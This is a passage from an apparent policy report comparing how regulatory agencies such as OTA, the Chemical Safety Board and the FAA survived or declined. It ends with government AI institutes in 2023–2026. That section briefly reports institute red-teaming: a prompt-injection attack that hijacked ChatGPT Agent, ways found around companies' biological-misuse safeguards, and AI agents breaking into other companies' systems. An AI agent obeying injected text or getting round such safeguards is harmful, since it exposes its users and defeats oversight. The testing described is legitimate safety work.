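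The main argument for abolishing OTA was that it duplicated other agencies' work. Ron Packard, who managed the bill in the House, said OTA had "done a good job" but that GAO and the Congressional Research Service could do the same work. But GAO's head, whose own agency was losing money and staff, told the Los Angeles Times (1995) that taking on OTA's work was "not too feasible".

Critics also said OTA was too slow. A typical study took 18 months to two years, and Congress had sometimes voted before it appeared. OTA's last director admitted that this happened, but said his staff gave interim findings when asked. The delay mattered less for problems that Congress took up repeatedly, such as an ageing population.

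Many Republicans had another reason to close OTA, which they seldom stated publicly. In 1984 OTA had published a paper in which the physicist Ashton Carter concluded that President Reagan's planned missile shield had only a remote chance of working as advertised. The paper had not gone through OTA's usual panels. Two later reports were more thorough but still pessimistic, and Democrats used the second to argue for cutting the programme.

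OTA's best-known defender was Amo Houghton, a Republican who would have chaired its board. He proposed moving most of its analysts to the Congressional Research Service, with a budget of $15 million. But the Senate Appropriations Committee objected that a merger would harm the research service, and Congress voted only enough money to close OTA. It shut on 29 September 1995.

Leary (1995), in *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors*, reported that OTA's supporters thought its neutrality had left it vulnerable. Gibbons told him, "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one." Only committee leaders could request studies, so most of the members elected in 1994 hardly knew OTA existed. Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, added that avoiding controversy had made OTA harder to tell apart from the other agencies that answered Congress's questions.

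Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) suggests that OTA might have survived if it had been less neutral and won the support of one party, but this seems doubtful. For most of OTA's existence the obvious choice was the Democrats, who controlled the House throughout that time, and an OTA allied with them would have been an even easier target in 1995.

The Congressional Budget Office is a better test, because it was also neutral and the new majority kept it. The law requires it to estimate the cost of bills that committees approve, so Congress uses its work regularly. In that autumn's budget fight, Republicans insisted that President Clinton accept its figures. The Congressional Research Service was also neutral, but it answered questions from every member, however junior. Neutrality therefore seems to have endangered OTA mainly because so few legislators needed it in their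 daily work.

No other body took over all of OTA's work. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, hired about 50 of its former staff, but the Academies' panels usually have to agree on a recommendation instead of setting out options. GAO tried one technology assessment in 2002 and had published only 16 by April 2020. In 2019, 24 years after OTA closed, GAO opened a larger science office with 49 staff and plans for up to 140, which would bring it close to OTA's size at closure. The law that created OTA remains in force, and the House voted $6 million to revive OTA that same year, but the final budget left the money out.

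### The Chemical Safety Board

The Chemical Safety Board investigates explosions, fires and toxic leaks at industrial plants, much as the NTSB investigates air crashes. It publishes its findings and recommends changes, but it cannot fine companies or require anyone to make them. Congress created it in 1990, after a 1984 leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and several American plants exploded. It did not open until 1998, partly because the Clinton administration wanted to drop it to save money. In recent years it has had fewer than 50 staff and a budget of about $14 million.

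President Trump has proposed closing the board in all six budgets he had sent to Congress by April 2026. His budget office argues that the board duplicates work that the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can do, according to Control Global's *Chemical Safety Board faces closure* (2025). Because the board is part of the executive branch, it has had to go along with these proposals. The Spokesman-Review reported that the board requested zero dollars for fiscal 2026.

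The president cannot abolish the board by himself because it exists by statute, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *CSB and the 119th Congress* (2025). But OTA's statute did not save it once Congress stopped funding it. For fiscal 2026, the House appropriations committee approved about $8.2 million for the board, and the Senate committee approved $14.4 million. In January 2026, Congress passed a bill that gave the board $14 million, by 397 votes to 28 in the House and 82 to 15 in the Senate, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*. These margins exaggerate support for the board, because the same bill funded several large departments.

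Safety+Health reported that a House subcommittee again approved about $8.2 million for the board for fiscal 2027, a cut of more than 41 per cent. Repeated threats like this can harm an agency even if it survives them. In 2018 the inspector general who audits the board warned that the proposal to close it was making it harder to recruit and keep staff.

The board's work overlaps with OSHA's less than the charge of duplication suggests. OSHA investigates mainly to find out whether an employer broke its rules, so it has little reason to ask whether the rules, or its own inspections, were inadequate. After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, the board blamed cost-cutting at BP but also criticised OSHA for rarely inspecting refineries thoroughly. OSHA began a national programme of refinery inspections in 2007.

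Other advice has had less effect. In 2006 the board urged OSHA to write a general rule on combustible dust. Two years later, a sugar dust explosion at a refinery in Georgia killed 14 people. OSHA began work on a rule in 2009 and dropped it in 2017.

The board has never run out of accidents to investigate. Companies have reported several hundred serious ones since 2020, when the board began requiring reports. But most hurt a few workers or neighbours and make only local news, so they seldom give legislators from other states a reason to care. Airline crashes, by contrast, make national news, and legislators fly constantly themselves.

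Continuing accidents show that the danger is real, but not that the board reduces it. Supporters can say that there would have been more accidents without the board's advice, while opponents can say that accidents keep happening despite it. When the advice does work, another body has usually written the rule or paid for the new equipment, and can take the credit.

### The Civil Aeronautics Board

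The Civil Aeronautics Board had far more power than either of these advisory bodies, but Congress still abolished it. The board decided which airlines could fly between which American cities and what they could charge. Congress set up this system in 1938 because it feared that unrestrained competition would bankrupt the young airlines and leave small towns without flights.

By the early 1970s there was good evidence against regulation by the Civil Aeronautics Board. The board had no authority over flights within a single state, so economists could compare fares with and without its control. In the mid-1970s a flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco cost about half as much as one of almost the same length from Chicago to Minneapolis. The board had also not let any new company join the major national airlines since 1938. This fits Stigler's view that industries use regulation to keep out competitors.

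Deregulation fits his theory less well, because Congress passed it with support from both parties even though most of the large airlines opposed it. President Carter signed the Airline Deregulation Act on 24 October 1978. One of its main champions, the economist Alfred Kahn, was the board's own chairman, according to the Independent Institute's *Airline Deregulation Act of 1978*. The act phased out the board's control over routes and fares and scheduled the board to close on 1 January 1985.

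Ending the board's main job still left many smaller ones. GAO's *Civil Aeronautics Board Should Expand Its Sunset Planning* (1980) warned that Congress would need to pass another law to transfer them, and that replacing the board's name with another agency's would not always be enough. A later GAO report found that it was still uncertain what would happen to the board's consumer protection work. Congress settled most of this in the *Civil Aeronautics Board Sunset Act of 1984*, only three months before the deadline.

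| The board's work | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Investigating accidents | Moved to the NTSB in 1967 |
| Controlling domestic routes and fares | Ended under the 1978 act |
| Subsidising flights to small towns | Moved to the Transportation Department |
| Checking that airlines were fit to operate | Moved to the Transportation Department |
| Collecting data on passengers and their journeys | Moved to the Transportation Department |
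| Approving airline mergers | Moved to the Transportation Department until 1989 |

The staff, records and unspent money for each continuing function moved with it, so the department did not have to start from nothing.

However, an agency that takes over a function may not perform it well. In 1986 the Transportation Department approved Northwest's merger with Republic and TWA's with Ozark, although the Justice Department had objected that both would reduce competition. Under the 1984 act, the Transportation Department's authority over airline mergers ended at the start of 1989, and the Justice Department became responsible for challenging them.

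The case for closing the Civil Aeronautics Board was strong because flights within California and Texas showed what happened without its control of fares. The FAA and the NTSB were already responsible for safety, so safety did not depend on that control. A body that tries to prevent rare disasters seldom has such a clear comparison, so evidence that it is no longer needed will usually be weaker.

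### Why the three had different fates

Congress abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had the most legal power of the three, and has kept the Chemical Safety Board, which cannot make a company follow its advice. Legal power therefore does not explain which of them survived. It matters more whether critics attacked the purpose of the work or only the body doing it. The critics of the Civil Aeronautics Board showed that controlling fares and routes did more harm than good, then had six years to decide what to keep. OTA's critics mostly accepted that Congress needed technical advice but said that others could provide it. They closed OTA within a year of taking power, without giving anyone else the staff to provide that advice.

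The Chemical Safety Board faces the same charge of duplication as OTA did, and its budget is smaller. It has so far been safer because the president, who wants to close it, needs Congress to agree. OTA's only client was Congress, which also paid for it. Once the new majority decided to make an example of OTA, the president could veto the bill that ended its funding, but he could not make Congress fund it.

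## What kept the older agencies expert, funded and relevant

Few technical agencies lose everything at once, as OTA did. More often, an agency loses its best people while keeping its income, or fails to act on what its staff know. The table compares eight bodies on expertise, budget and relevance. It leaves out the Civil Aeronautics Board, which Congress closed because its main task did more harm than good.

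| Body | Expertise | Budget | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA | Thinner on aircraft design as delegation grew | Fairly steady, from taxes on flying | High, but slow to act on its own data |
| FDA | Strong until the departures of 2025 | Secure for drug review, less so for other work | High |
| NIST | Strong, with recent losses | Enough to survive, not to repair its buildings | Wide but hard to see |
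| NRC | Strong, but down about 500 staff since 2024 | Tied to the industry's workload | High |
| NISA (Japan, 2001–12) | Weak | Little evidence either way | Low for tsunamis, despite legal powers |
| British nuclear inspectorate | Short of inspectors until pay improved | Secure, from fees | High |
| OTA | Strong | Stable until Congress ended it | Occasional |
| Chemical Safety Board | Small specialist staff | Small and under repeated threat | Occasional |

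Approval power did most for relevance and fees did most for budgets, but no arrangement reliably kept an agency expert.

Eight cases cannot show how much each cause contributed. Six causes, each present or absent, can combine in 64 ways, and eight cases can illustrate at most eight of those combinations. Six of the eight cases are American, so they have dealt with many of the same Congresses and presidents. The causes also reinforce one another, since a respected agency may win more power, and more power may attract better staff. But a single case can show that a cause was not enough by itself, or that an agency managed without it.

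### Approval power and user fees

Approval power brings an agency work even when nobody is worried. The FDA always has drug applications to review, whereas OTA depended on Congress choosing to use its reports. But Japan's nuclear regulator, NISA, had legal power over reactors and still did not make TEPCO prepare for a large tsunami. NIST stays relevant without approval power because developers in much of the world voluntarily use its cryptography standards.

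An agency can also keep this power after losing the knowledge needed to use it well. Boeing needed the FAA's approval for the 737 MAX whether or not anyone at the agency fully understood MCAS. At the end of 2025, according to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Oversight and Certification Workforce Plan*, 1,889 designees (outsiders authorised to act for the agency) and 63 authorised organisations worked on aircraft certification. The FAA had 728 safety engineers of its own and 57 inspectors for the manufacture of large transport aircraft. It forecast 53 of these inspectors for each of the next two years. It may need fewer if Boeing does more of the final checks, but that also leaves fewer people to check Boeing's work.

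User fees can protect an agency from legislators who have lost interest in it. They helped the FDA's drug programme grow for decades, but they did not stop the NRC from shrinking when the expected boom in reactor building did not happen. The terms of the fees explain part of the difference, because the appropriations floor gives drug companies a reason to defend the FDA's public funding, while a cut to the NRC saves its licensees money. The FDA's fees also come with deadlines that may have rushed some decisions.

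A secure income does not guarantee that an agency can hire or keep people. The British inspectorate charged the nuclear industry for its work but could not match the industry's salaries. The FDA had drug fees left over at the end of fiscal 2025, but its drug centre lost more than a thousand staff that year.

The FAA's ticket taxes did not prevent staff losses either. Its safety branch had about 7,700 staff in September 2024, according to the FAA's *AVS Workforce Plan*, and 7,477 in January 2026. AVweb's *FAA Faces Staffing Crisis Amid Wave Of Departures* reported that more than 1,200 people had left the agency as a whole under a programme to cut labour costs. The FAA said engineers and inspectors were not part of the programme, but both groups shrank that year.

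### Technical work in-house

NIST's history is the best evidence for keeping technical work inside an agency, because its own specialists let it take on new tasks as politicians' concerns changed. OTA's staff also did respected work, but the agency still lost its funding.

Research on regulatory capture suggests that expertise can also protect an agency's independence. Moss and Carpenter's *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* summarises a comparison by the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. He asked why the FDA, the Department of Agriculture and the Centers for Disease Control had kept some independence from the industries they regulate, while the federal firearms bureau had been much less independent of gun dealers. The three health regulators had developed their own scientific expertise and formed alliances with many different groups. However, an independent agency may also find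 it easier to recruit scientists, so the comparison does not establish whether expertise or independence came first.

In the same volume, the political scientist Nolan McCarty argued that regulators of complex industries need career paths that depend less on those industries. The FAA's safety branch is far from this. Its employees join at an average age of 46, because the agency wants people with long experience, and it competes with industry for them. These recruits know how aircraft fail in practice, which a graduate trained entirely by the government might not. But the agency depends on other employers to train its future staff. The British inspectorate did too, until reactor building stopped and few young engineers entered the field.

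The 2025 collision near Washington is the clearest evidence that an agency needs more than expertise. FAA controllers had recognised the danger of the helicopter route and proposed changing it, but their managers did not act. The FAA needed a way for people who understood a hazard to force a decision, or at least get a written answer.

Agencies can also lose expertise without knowing exactly what they have lost. GAO found that the Transportation Department had not consistently assessed skill gaps in its most important jobs, and recommended that the FAA collect fuller information. GAO had made a similar criticism of the NRC in 2017. An agency that replaces retiring specialists with new engineers can restore its headcount long before it restores its expertise.

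### Warnings from precursor events

U.S. airlines provide the best evidence for the value of studying precursor events, the smaller failures and errors that can lead to accidents. The industry and the FAA used reports of pilots' mistakes and data from routine flights to keep looking for dangers after crashes had become rare. The NRC did something similar with equipment failures and near misses. No one can separate the effect of the data from the effect of better equipment and training in either case.

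But the FAA had years of data on close encounters between aircraft around Washington and did not recognise the growing risk. An agency has to decide in advance what it will do when warnings accumulate. The NRC does this with colour ratings that tie each finding to a usual response. The ratings failed at Davis-Besse because inspectors had not recognised the problem, so there was no finding to rate.

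The FAA has also had trouble using old records in its maintenance inspections. Behm (2026), who was then running the Transportation Department's inspector general's office, told Congress in *Oversight of Department of Transportation Programs and Activities* that inspectors did not consistently review past violations to see which ones recurred. They therefore missed chances to deal with the underlying causes.

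Behm also warned that staff shortages could distort the models the FAA uses to decide where to inspect. The agency sometimes inspects by video when an inspector would normally go in person, and the models do not account for the extra uncertainty. Suppose two airlines have ten faults each, and inspectors find eight at the first in person but only four at the second by video. A model that treated both inspections alike would rate the second airline as half as risky, and the FAA might send its next inspectors to the first even though both have the same number of faults.

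### Investigators and auditors

An outside investigator can say what an agency would rather not, as the NTSB did after the 2025 collision and the NRC's inspector general did after Davis-Besse. But they could not make anyone act sooner. The NTSB spent eighteen years asking for equipment that shows pilots where nearby aircraft are, and GAO had warned about the FAA's delegation decades before the MAX crashes.

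Even an ignored recommendation can be useful later, because it gives legislators a specific remedy when public attention returns. Investigators therefore need money in quiet years, but it is hard to justify their budgets by pointing to accidents they prevented. Behm's office can make its case more easily because it claims to have returned $25 for every dollar of its appropriation in fiscal 2025, though that figure includes its work on waste and fraud as well as safety. The Chemical Safety Board has no comparable savings to show Congress.

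Adding a second regulator does not help if neither has the necessary knowledge. Japan had two nuclear safety bodies before 2011, and neither knew enough about tsunamis. Moss and Carpenter discuss an argument by the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort that dividing power among regulators makes collusion with industry harder, because each regulator has only part of the information and a firm would have to win over more than one. But McCarty's work suggests that when expertise is scarce, division spreads the experts more thinly and makes each regulator rely more on industry.

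### Several groups that need the work

Having several groups of users helped NIST survive. Scientists defended its director in 1953, military officials feared losing its weapons designers, and manufacturers still need its measurements. By contrast, few legislators relied on the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which did not survive.

Broad support has done more to prevent agencies from being closed than to fund their maintenance. NIST's users did not secure enough money for its buildings, since each relied on only a small part of the laboratory. The FDA relies on support from doctors, patients and drug companies, but that support did not prevent it from losing more than a fifth of its workforce in 2025 and early 2026. Those groups had more success with particular products, such as Moderna's flu vaccine.

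The political scientist Gunnar Trumbull, whose work Moss and Carpenter discuss, argues that large, scattered groups such as consumers organise much more effectively than Stigler assumed, partly because people see their demands as legitimate. AIDS patients and the families of crash victims did organise effectively. But these groups formed when people were dying or had already died, and successful prevention doesn't create such groups.

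### How quiet were the quiet periods?

The FAA and the FDA have faced repeated disasters since they were founded. Air crashes in 1974, 1996 and 2009 each led to new safety work. Congress strengthened drug regulation after sulfanilamide, thalidomide and Vioxx. In 1976, after the Dalkon Shield contraceptive had injured many women, it also gave the FDA approval power over high-risk medical devices. The agencies' long survival is therefore weaker evidence than it seems of what would happen without disasters.

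American nuclear power since 1979 and American airlines from 2009 to 2025 come closest to quiet periods, but accidents abroad interrupted both. The MAX crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia forced Congress to reconsider delegation, and after Fukushima the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for a long loss of power. In the calm years, Congress also pressed both regulators to do less.

Disasters have long prompted stricter regulation, but they do not always do so. *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen, 2014) lists mining accidents, railway accidents and cholera among the crises that led to new rules in the nineteenth century. A study that starts with new rules will miss the disasters that produced none. *Policy Shock*, which Balleisen edited with three colleagues, instead examines how governments responded to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. Their responses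 ranged from cosmetic measures that disguised inaction to new agencies and stricter standards. The book's concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017), describes a large literature on crises as a spur to regulation.

Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* identifies conditions under which a disaster changes policy, including media attention, importance to a large part of the public, groups campaigning on the issue, and ideas that somebody has already worked out. All four were present after the collision near Washington. Airline safety concerns millions of passengers, the families campaigned, and the NTSB already had a remedy. The Chemical Safety Board also had a remedy ready for combustible dust, but most Americans do not work near such dust, and OSHA eventually dropped the rule. An agency can prepare ideas in a quiet period, but it has little control over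 the other conditions.

A long calm might even make the public react more strongly to the next crisis. Wiener (2014) suggested that people judge a crisis against the usual level of risk, so a safer society may find the same event more scandalous. The Colgan crash of 2009 fits this idea, since that one accident, which killed 50 people, led Congress to change the rules for every new airline co-pilot. The idea would be hard to prove from a few crashes, however, because the campaign by the victims' families could also explain the change.

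Change after a disaster may also have little to do with its causes. Birkland, in *Can Investigations of Disasters Go beyond Rhetoric to Yield Meaningful Lessons?*, distinguishes five common patterns:

- The government changes policy at once without trying to learn from the event, as with the USA Patriot Act after the attacks of September 2001.
- It publishes an incomplete investigation that states the obvious or protects officials.
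- It investigates, but adopts changes that bear little relation to the findings.
- It investigates thoroughly and then changes nothing, which Birkland says happens after some air accidents.
- It investigates thoroughly and changes policy as a result, as NASA did after losing the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003.

He calls the reports in the first three patterns "fantasy learning documents" because officials write them largely for show. People with an existing cause can also use a disaster to promote it, whether or not their proposals would have prevented the deaths.

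Governments often reorganise a regulator after a crisis, but the value of doing so is uncertain. According to *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2012), they overhauled regulators after the financial crisis, the 2010 Gulf oil spill and Fukushima, assuming that an agency performs worse when it has duties besides regulation. That concern was reasonable for NISA, whose parent ministry promoted nuclear power. But Carrigan's later study of the Minerals Management Service, the American offshore oil regulator, found that voters and legislators had also favoured the industry and had given the agency conflicting aims. A new agency may face the same pressure. The Atomic Energy Commission's promotional attitude, for example, survived for years in the NRC.

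### Which theories predicted this?

Bernstein's theory that regulators decline with age has held up poorly. The idea dates to at least 1892, when Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission. "The older such a Commission gets to be," he wrote, the more it would adopt the railways' view. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, point out that scholars have repeatedly cited this letter as evidence of capture, although it contains only a prediction by a man with a stake in the matter.

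Meier and Plumlee tested the theory on eight regulatory agencies over their whole histories and found that ageing agencies did not necessarily lose political support, become more rigid or fall further under their industries' influence. The nuclear cases are consistent with this finding. NISA was only ten years old when the tsunami reached Fukushima, and the NRC was 25 when it introduced its risk-based inspections.

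Stigler's theory fits the Civil Aeronautics Board's protection of established airlines better than it fits safety regulation. Moss and Carpenter think that firms now more often try to weaken regulation than to use it against competitors. The utilities' complaints about the NRC in the 1990s and the manufacturers' campaign for more delegation at the FAA were both attempts to weaken regulation. Weingast (1978) also tentatively found that several agencies' budgets did not fit the idea that industries had designed regulation as a cartel.

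The right response to industry influence also depends on how strong that influence is. Moss and Carpenter call capture "strong" if regulation leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, and "weak" if regulation still helps the public but less than it should. Suppose a regulation has benefits of 100 and costs of 40 (invented figures), so the public gains 60. If industry influence wastes 20 of this, the public still gains 40 and would do better to reform the agency than abolish it. If it wastes 70, the public loses 10, and abolition may be sensible. The control of air fares was arguably strong capture. The FAA's deference to Boeing was at most weak capture, since few people would want to fly in airliners that no government had certified.

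Downs correctly expected most agencies to outlive the alarm that created them, but his theory does not explain why the FDA's drug programme kept growing in calmer years, when fees and new duties brought in money. McCubbins and Schwartz's "fire alarm" theory fits the record better, since politicians responded quickly to delayed flights and drugs but slowly to shortages of inspectors. Evidence from coal mining also supports Weingast's expectation that regulators toughen when the public takes notice. Moss and Carpenter cite a study by political scientists Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer, which found that mine safety regulators were more aggressive after well-publicised disasters.

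Carpenter's theory of reputation explains why scientists could save NIST's director in 1953, but it does not easily explain the FDA's losses in 2025. Carpenter and Lewis found that agencies were less likely to be closed when different parties controlled the presidency and Congress. OTA was closed under divided government anyway, probably because it belonged to Congress and the president's support could not save it.

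These theories give too little attention to presidents who want a smaller government workforce. Agencies with and without approval power lost staff in 2025, and it made little difference whether fees, ticket taxes or appropriations paid the salaries. Gordon and Hafer's research suggests that this is not unique to one administration, because political appointees measurably changed mine safety enforcement, over and above the industry's influence. Much of the older research treats regulated firms as the main threat to an agency's independence, but in 2025 and 2026, as FDA reviewers were leaving, some of those firms were asking the agency how it had spent their fees.

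## Government AI institutes from 2023 to 2026

The AI institutes have not yet been through a quiet period. Governments set them up amid the alarm that followed ChatGPT, and by 2026 AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, had broken into other companies' systems. The institutes' record therefore indicates only what expertise, money and influence they would have when a quiet period began, not how they would cope if alignment turned out to be easy. The American institute would have expertise but little money or influence.

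### The American institute under three names

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, two days after an executive order on AI, and put it inside NIST. Congress passed no law to create it, so a later administration could rename, redirect or close it. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the institute test their models before and after release.

The first director left soon after President Trump returned to office. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Officials said dropping "safety" reflected a shift towards innovation and standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that Trump began calling artificial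 intelligence "super intelligence" in September 2026. CAISI became CAISSI that autumn.

The US institute continued much of its earlier work after it was renamed. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and its main supporter in Congress, said in January 2026 that it had had "many of the same functions" under both presidents. The first renaming may have helped it survive, because the Trump administration could keep the staff while dropping "safety", a word it associated with the Biden administration.

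*CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them of unreleased models. That month it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, having renegotiated its earlier ones to suit the new administration. Developers often give CAISI versions of a model with the safeguards weakened or removed, so that testers can measure capabilities that the model's refusals would otherwise hide. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, with experts from other agencies taking part.

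CAISI also does some work that has little to do with catastrophe. In March 2026 it agreed to help the General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's purchasing, evaluate AI tools for other agencies. *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation* (Smith, 2026) reports that CAISI would supply ways to measure how secure and reliable a tool is before and after an agency adopts it. Agencies would need this help even if alignment were easy. The work resembles the everyday services that have kept the rest of NIST going, though it is too new for many agencies to depend on it.

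### Sidelined in 2026

In the summer of 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. AI institutes exist to inform such decisions, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI played only a peripheral part in them. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the model went offline, and its director held technical talks with the company. The decisions themselves resulted from a contest among people with access to the president, including the treasury secretary, the White House chief of staff and several business leaders.

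According to Transformer, many people think CAISI has some of the best technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, who previously led alignment work at OpenAI. Lack of skill therefore does not explain the institute's limited influence. But nobody in the government or at the AI companies has to listen to its staff. Transformer may favour a stronger institute, since its main funder, the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving, also funds work on AI safety. Even so, the events it describes suggest that CAISI has little influence.

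CAISI's leadership was also unstable. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards the company. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST became acting director as well. An institute that recruits from AI companies will often hire people whose former employers have political opponents, but a rule against hiring them would exclude many of the people who best understand the models.

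In June the administration stopped CAISSI from publishing its assessments. An executive order of 2 June had told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models. Publishing a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks could help an attacker, but secrecy also withholds findings that researchers and customers could use safely. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, made this case in a letter asking two White House officials to let publication continue where possible (Budd, 2026). He noted that CAISSI's reports on security flaws in Chinese models had helped American businesses avoid them.

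The halt was only partial, since CAISSI's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that NIST says the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. A report on a Chinese competitor is less likely to embarrass an American developer or the officials who approved its model, so it is weak evidence that CAISSI is free to publish unwelcome findings.

Two former officials anonymously told the Associated Press, in the story ABC News published in November, that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials there could alter or suppress its findings to please the AI industry. Others reply that closeness to the president could bring CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money.

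The reply is somewhat persuasive, because CAISSI had little say over Mythos when the institute was further from the White House. But the publishing halt makes the critics' fear harder to dismiss. When the Commerce Secretary tried to remove Allen Astin in 1953, scientists could defend the Bureau's battery tests because they could read them. If CAISSI's assessments stay secret, outsiders will not be able to tell whether an official has softened one, or defend the original findings.

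### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's institute began as a taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 with £100 million in funding. It became the AI Safety Institute that November, when Britain hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He said it would focus on serious security risks, such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech.

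The institute continued its work on misalignment after the name change. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research, with support from other governments, charities and AI companies. A minister who wanted to save money could still cut this work while keeping the tests for weapons and cybercrime.

Published comparisons of the two institutes' budgets seem to disagree, mostly because they count American funding differently. Transformer says the British institute has almost six times CAISSI's funding, while the Associated Press says it has about eight times. CAISSI receives $10 million a year in appropriations. It also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving agencies' technology. Transformer includes half the loan, for a 2026 total of about $15 million, while the Associated Press counts only the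 appropriation.

15 × 6 = 90 and 10 × 8 = 80

Both ratios therefore imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million. In 2025, the British institute reported yearly funding of £66 million, or about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound. CAISI's position is weaker than the $15 million suggests, because the loan runs out after two years.

The British institute has more than three times as many staff as CAISSI, according to Transformer, and has said that more than 100 of them are technical. It has advertised technical posts at between £65,000 and £145,000 a year by adding an allowance to ordinary civil service pay. AI companies pay their best researchers several times as much, but the institute still has more freedom to compete on pay than Britain's nuclear inspectorate had for decades. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that CAISSI needed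 money to bring in talented people for "tours of duty". Short stays keep an institute's knowledge current in a field that changes every few months, but experts leave at about the time they have learned how the government works, and many will be thinking about their next job in the industry.

There is good evidence that both institutes have changed AI products. In September 2025 OpenAI described two security flaws that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent, a system that can use websites on a person's behalf. OpenAI's engineers had thought the flaws were harmless because of other protections. CAISI's staff combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent through text it reads, and the attack succeeded about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the agent's computer and impersonated its user on other sites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

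The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on ways around its safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI changed its systems in response to some. Anthropic said the same month that testers from the two governments had found a way around its safeguards serious enough that the company redesigned them. Both companies credited the institutes voluntarily, but they benefit from looking cooperative and chose which findings to publicise.

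All these faults concerned security and misuse. The British institute has also tested Anthropic's models for misaligned behaviour before release, but it is harder to find a model that changed as a result. Testers can check whether a way round a safeguard works, and an engineer can close it in a day. Signs that a model might pursue its own aims are more ambiguous, and developers have no equally quick remedy for them.

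By July 2026 the British institute had more visible influence than CAISSI. Transformer reported that OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had found, and none that CAISSI had found. CAISSI may have found some that the companies left out of these reports, especially in classified tests. But the lack of any published CAISSI findings fits the other signs that it had been pushed aside.

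The British institute has no regulatory powers either. Kyle said in 2024 that the government would make companies' voluntary agreements binding, but it had not done so by the time Transformer compared the institutes. The institute's influence came partly from its connections. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Its interim director came from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre.

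Closeness to the head of government can therefore help an institute, as defenders of CAISI's new arrangement hope. But the British institute had a budget, a staff and a record of publishing before it had these connections, and it has continued to publish. That relationship has also not yet been tested by a finding that a prime minister badly wanted to suppress.

### The European AI Office

The European Union gave its AI Office legal powers that neither of these institutes has. The European Commission, the EU's executive, created the office in 2024. The AI Act, adopted the same year, puts the Commission in charge of supervising general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

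These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. The Commission can demand documents and access to a model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and order the developer to fix a risk. If that is not enough, it can restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

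A developer still does not need the Commission's consent before releasing a model. The office's power is closer to the FDA's power after 2007 to order a new warning on a drug already on sale than to its power to approve or reject a new drug application.

But the law gives the office work to do whether or not the public is worried. A code of practice published in July 2025, which most leading developers have signed, names loss of control over a model as one of the risks they must assess. Even if alignment turned out to be easy, companies that follow the code would have to keep assessing that risk, and the office would have to keep checking their work, until the rules changed. CAISI, by contrast, could stop testing for misalignment as soon as its director lost interest.

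The AI Act also sets up a panel of independent scientists who can formally warn the Commission that a model poses a serious risk. Air traffic controllers who worried about the helicopter route near Washington had no such channel. The Commission does not have to agree with a warning, but it cannot easily claim afterwards that it was unaware of the concern.

The office may be weak in other respects. In 2025 it had more than 125 staff, but many of them worked on research funding, innovation and the spread of AI through European industry. The office therefore both promotes AI and regulates it, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with nuclear power. Its enforcement powers were only four months old in December 2026, so it was not yet clear how it would use them against a company that refused to comply. Japan's nuclear regulator also had strong powers, but it knew too little to use them well.

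Some smaller countries keep much of the technical work outside government. Singapore made a research centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety institute in 2024. Canada launched an institute that November with C$50 million over five years, and funds some of its research through CIFAR, which brings together academics from many universities. These institutes can use experts who would not take a civil service job. But their governments have fewer staff who can judge the results, a problem the FAA had with Boeing.

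### What the Hugging Face attack did for funding

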